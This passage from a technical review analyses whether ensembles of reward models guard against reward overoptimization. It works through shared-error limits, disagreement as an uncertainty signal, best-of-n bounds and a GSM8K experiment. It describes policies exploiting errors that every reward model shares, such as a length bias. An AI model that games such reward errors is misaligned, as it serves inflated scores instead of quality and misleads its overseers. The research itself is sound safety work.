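An ensemble's average can therefore be reliable even when its members disagree widely. For example, if an ensemble of five has a shared error variance of 0.9 and an individual error variance of 0.1, the variance of the average's error is 0.9 + 0.1/5 = 0.92, and the expected disagreement is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. In a second ensemble with the two variances swapped, the average's error has a variance of 0.28 and the expected disagreement is 0.72. The second ensemble's members disagree nine times as much, but the error variance of their average is less than a third as large.

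That comparison is between two ensembles, but a conservative scoring rule compares answers within one ensemble, where disagreement can be a useful warning. If the shared variance is 0.5 for every answer, and the individual variance is 0.5 for ordinary answers and 5 for strange ones, the average error has a variance of 0.6 on ordinary answers and 1.5 on strange ones. The expected disagreement also rises, from 0.4 to 4, so penalizing disagreement steers the policy away from answers whose average score is less reliable.

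No such penalty can detect a shared error. Afrin and Shihab prove this with a short substitution. Take any function h that gives each answer a number and averages zero over the candidates. Now suppose that the true quality is q + h instead of q, and that every member's error is e_j − h instead of e_j. Each score is the same as before, because

(q + h) + b_j + (e_j − h) = q + b_j + e_j

Five reward models might all give a long answer 3 points and a short one 2. The long answer may really be a point better, or the two may be equally good and every model may be adding a point for length. The scores are the same in both cases, so the mean, minimum, variance or any other statistic calculated from them can't be used to tell the cases apart. The doubled summaries that Eisenstein and colleagues found may be an example of this.

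To tell the two cases apart, a researcher needs either outside evidence about quality or an assumption about how the errors arise. CARE, a method for combining judges' scores, assumes that the scores reflect a mixture of quality and hidden influences such as length, so its results depend on how accurate that assumption is.

### Does disagreement predict the errors that remain?

The proof does not show how well disagreement tracks error in practice, where ensemble members' errors are partly shared. Gleave and Irving tested this in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*. They trained one reward model, the oracle, on a full dataset of human comparisons between summaries, then trained an ensemble on a smaller set of comparisons labeled by sampling from the oracle's predicted probabilities. Because they knew the correct probability for every pair, they could measure the ensemble's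 error as the KL divergence between its prediction and the oracle's.

The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with 3 members and 0.36 with 42, the best result in the experiment. If both quantities followed bell curves, a correlation of 0.36 would mean that the pair with more disagreement has the larger error in about 62% of comparisons between two pairs, versus 50% by chance.

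Ensemble disagreement was too weak a signal to be useful for choosing which pairs to label. Gleave and Irving selected 4,096 comparisons, each time taking the pair with the most disagreement out of 16 drawn at random. The resulting reward model was no more accurate than one trained on random pairs.

They suggest that ensembles of thousands might estimate uncertainty well enough, which seems doubtful. The variance among three scores is a noisy estimate, so using 42 members should bring some improvement even if the underlying disagreement is no more informative. Adding more members of the same kind makes the estimate more precise but can't reveal the errors they share.

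*RewardUQ* compared four ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty, using language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Two were low-compute ensembles, one with 20 small output networks on a fixed language model and the other with eight adapters. The third made repeated predictions with parts of one model randomly switched off. The fourth used a single output layer and calculated uncertainty from how well the training data covered an answer, much as AdvPO does.

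Each method gives every answer a range of plausible scores. Its prediction of which of two answers is better counts as confident if their ranges don't overlap. If the first answer's range is 1.4 to 2.6 and the second's is 0.8 to 1.2, the method confidently predicts that the first is better. If people prefer the second, the prediction is confident and wrong, which is the most harmful kind of error for a method that penalizes uncertainty.

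No method was best across all models and datasets, though the method with a single output layer ranked highest in most settings. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that kept the language model fixed did much better when that model had already been trained as a reward model on about 26 million comparisons. Increasing model size brought diminishing returns, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence. As models grew, confident errors fell more slowly than confident correct predictions rose.

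*RewardUQ* measured these results on RewardBench's fixed pairs of answers and did not optimize a policy against any of the reward models. The members of each ensemble also shared most of their weights, so the results provide little evidence about ensembles whose members were pretrained separately.

Disagreement alone is weaker evidence. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports that ten reward models trained on the same data disagreed on RewardBench, and interprets this as meaningful variation in what they had learned. That may be right, but even meaningful variation can be a poor guide to which answers the ensemble overrates.

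Afrin and Shihab also ran a small pilot in which they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with direct preference optimization on either high-disagreement prompts or random ones. A separate reward model scored the results. Across three random seeds, the high-disagreement version scored 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002 higher. The average difference is 0.023, with a 95% interval from −0.023 to 0.069, so the pilot can't show whether choosing high-disagreement prompts helps. It also tests disagreement as a way to choose training data, not as a penalty against overoptimization.

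### How far selection can exploit the remaining error

Afrin and Shihab also calculate how much best-of-n can exploit the remaining error when it chooses among n candidates by an ensemble's mean score.

Let z be the average error on one candidate and v its variance. They assume that large errors are at least as rare as under a normal distribution, which means that for every λ

average of exp(λz) ≤ exp(λ²v/2)

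The largest of K errors is at most (1/λ) log of the sum of all K values of exp(λz). On average, this is at most

(log K)/λ + λv/2

The best choice of λ is √(2 log K / v), which gives

expected largest error ≤ √(2v log K)

The selected answer's error can't exceed the largest error among the candidates. On average, its score therefore overstates its quality by at most the average largest error, apart from the constant offset. Its quality falls short of the best candidate's by at most twice that amount, because in the worst case the ensemble overrates the selected answer and underrates the best one.

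With σ² = 1 and 32 candidates, the limit on overstatement for a single reward model is √(2 log 32) = 2.63. An ensemble of five members with ρ = 0.5 has v = 0.6, which lowers the limit to 2.04, the same as for a single model with 8 candidates. In this theory, the ensemble's advantage over early stopping is that it can search more candidates with the same limit on overstatement. At 12,500 candidates, the largest number that Coste and colleagues used, the ensemble has the same limit as a single model with about 290 candidates.

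If quality and errors both follow normal distributions, one can calculate the average outcome as well as the limit. The highest of 32 scores is on average 2.07 standard deviations above the mean. With a quality variance of 1 and an error variance of v, a share 1/(1 + v) of that excess is quality and the rest is error.

| Reward models | v | Score of selected answer | True quality | Overstatement |
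|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1.0 | 2.93 | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| Five, ρ = 0.5 | 0.6 | 2.62 | 1.64 | 0.98 |
| Five, independent | 0.2 | 2.27 | 1.89 | 0.38 |

The correlated ensemble reduces overstatement by 33% but raises true quality by only 12%. The proxy–gold gap can therefore shrink by much more than the answers improve.

The limits are also loose. Afrin and Shihab simulated 120 combinations of ensemble size, correlation and number of candidates. The overstatement never exceeded 56% of its limit, and the shortfall from the best candidate never exceeded 12% of its limit. The formula is more useful for comparing ensembles than for predicting how much quality an application will lose.

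The normal model also can't explain overoptimization, because in that model true quality keeps rising with K. True quality can decline only if the errors depend on quality or behave differently among the highest scores.

The guarantee extends to a search that uses earlier scores to choose new candidates, but only if the errors still average zero given the results so far. PPO can easily violate this condition by moving the policy toward answers that all the reward models overrate. The theory therefore supports using ensembles for best-of-n with a modest number of candidates more strongly than for policy training.

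### Five reward models and 120 math problems

For their main experiment, Afrin and Shihab used GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. SmolLM2, a small language model with 360 million parameters, wrote 32 answers to each of 320 problems. Five public reward models scored the answers. Three use DeBERTa, a fairly small language model design, and the other two use Gemma 2B and Mistral 7B. An answer's quality was 1 if its final number was correct and 0 otherwise.

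The experiment tested all 31 possible combinations of the five reward models, from single models to the full set. When one model is compared with one ensemble, the ensemble may win simply because it includes a better model. Testing every combination avoids this problem, since the single-model baseline is the average over all five models. The experiment used 200 problems for fitting and calibration, and the reported results come from the other 120.

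The full ensemble's selected quality was 0.028 higher than the average single model's (95% interval 0.003 to 0.058). That is about three more correct answers on 120 problems, with an interval from less than one to seven. Score inflation, the amount by which the selected answer's score exceeds its quality after removing the prompt's offset, fell by 0.107 (0.080 to 0.139). As in the calculation with normal errors, the ensemble reduced inflation much more than it improved the answers.

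The six ways of using the five reward models gave similar results. The table converts the published averages into numbers of problems.

| Selection from 32 candidates | Correct answers out of 120 |
|---|---|
| Best single reward model, chosen in advance | 9 |
| CARE | 11 |
| Mean | 12 |
| Worst-case | 13 |
| Mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation | 13 |
| Weights chosen to minimize the estimated error variance | 13 |
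| Perfect selection | 44 |

None of the differences from the mean is statistically clear, and the three rules that beat it did so by one problem. The rules differed more in score inflation. The mean inflated scores less than the worst-case rule, the standard-deviation penalty, CARE and the best single model. Only the error-minimizing weights did about as well as the mean.

Choosing the best single reward model in advance hardly helped. The chosen model found 9 correct answers, while the average single model found about 8.6. This is weak evidence because there were so few correct answers, but Coste and colleagues had also found that performance on held-out data was a poor guide to which reward model would hold up best.

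The generator's weakness limits what the experiment can show. Only about 3% of its answers were correct, so picking at random would solve about four of the 120 problems. For 76 problems, it produced no correct answer, so an ensemble could affect the result only on the other 44. The reward models were also trained on general preferences, and a model trained to check mathematics might make very different errors.

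The optimization was also mild. Afrin and Shihab chose among 32 answers, which corresponds to 2.5 nats by the usual formula, and did not train a policy. They do not report whether a single reward model would have done better with fewer candidates, and they do not compare the ensemble with a single reward model that uses the same compute.

A smaller test with a better generator weakly suggests that larger reward models rank answers more accurately. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote eight answers per problem, and 37% were correct. Among problems with at least one correct answer, an ensemble of DeBERTa reward models ranked a correct answer first 62% of the time. Single reward models based on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B did so 66% and 73% of the time. These larger models need far more compute, so the result supports using one when that compute is available, but doesn't show that it would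 beat an ensemble given equal compute.

A more realistic version of the experiment is feasible. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) used 33 reward models and language-model judges to choose among answers from a 70-billion-parameter model. The reward models had up to 72 billion parameters, and the baselines included the highest-ranked single reward model and a plain ensemble of the top ten. Repeating the 31-combination design at that scale would show whether the small gain in quality grows when the generator is competent.

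### When the yardstick is wrong

Most writing tasks have no correct answer to check against, so researchers measure quality with another reward model. Suppose that model's score is q + η, where q is the true quality and η is the model's error. The measured error of ensemble member j is then e_j − η instead of its true error, e_j.

Every member's measured error includes the yardstick's error, η, so η looks the same as an error that all the members share. If η has variance τ² and is independent of the members' errors, it adds τ² to the variance of each measured error, to the covariance of every pair, and to the variance of the average measured error. It doesn't change the disagreement among members.

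This affects the estimate that four reward models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, because Afrin and Shihab measured errors against a separate Llama-based reward model. If the four models' errors have variance σ² = 1 and correlation ρ = 0.25, the true effective number is 4/1.75 = 2.3. But if the reference model's own errors have variance τ² = 0.6, the measured variances are 1.6 and the covariances 0.85, which gives a measured correlation of 0.53 and an effective number of 1.5. The four models may therefore be more diverse than the estimate suggests.

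The usual gold-model experiment has the opposite problem, because the proxies can learn the gold model's biases from its labels. A shared bias raises both the proxy and gold scores, so the difference between them doesn't show it.

For example, suppose half of each proxy's error variance relative to human judgment comes from a bias that all five proxies inherited from the gold model, and the other half is individual. Measured against human judgment, the five proxies are worth 1.67 independent ones. Measured against the gold model, they seem to be worth five, because only the individual errors remain. The experiment would correctly measure how well the ensemble recovers the gold scores but exaggerate how well it protects against answers that people dislike.

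Real cases probably fall between these extremes, since proxies learn some of the gold model's errors and miss others. Gold-model results alone can't show which effect is larger. Eisenstein and colleagues found that a judge trained on the same preference data detected less overoptimization than a separately trained one, which suggests that inherited errors matter.

Two yardsticks can solve the problem under strict conditions. If e is the ensemble's average error and the yardsticks have errors η₁ and η₂, multiplying the two measured errors gives

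(e − η₁)(e − η₂) = e² − eη₁ − eη₂ + η₁η₂

If all three errors average zero and are uncorrelated, the last three terms average zero over many answers, leaving the average of e², which is the true variance of the ensemble's error. Afrin and Shihab checked this in a simulation where the true variance was 0.625. The estimate was 1.626 with one yardstick whose error variance was 1, and 0.623 with two yardsticks.

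Two gold models trained on similar preference data would not meet these conditions. If both yardsticks and all the ensemble members reward length equally, the bias cancels out of both measured errors, so the second yardstick doesn't help detect it. Afrin and Shihab recommend yardsticks that work in different ways, such as an exact answer checker and a separate reward model. For open-ended writing, human ratings could replace the checker if the raters don't share the reward model's biases.

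Using reward models from different families isn't enough to make their errors independent, and the models may not be reliable for evaluating ensembles either. The Llama and Mistral reward models' rankings of answers to math problems had a correlation of 0.42. On open-ended prompts, the correlation was −0.21, so they tended slightly to rank the same answers in opposite orders. An ensemble that looks better when evaluated with one of these models could easily look worse with the other.

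Deriving a guarantee from two measures also takes a lot of data. Afrin and Shihab tried this on the math problems, using the correct answers and a reward model as the two measures. With 80 pairs of answers, the allowance for sampling error was 0.61, while the estimated variances were typically about 0.017, so every resulting guarantee was too weak to rule anything out. They calculate that a useful guarantee would need roughly 100,000 pairs.
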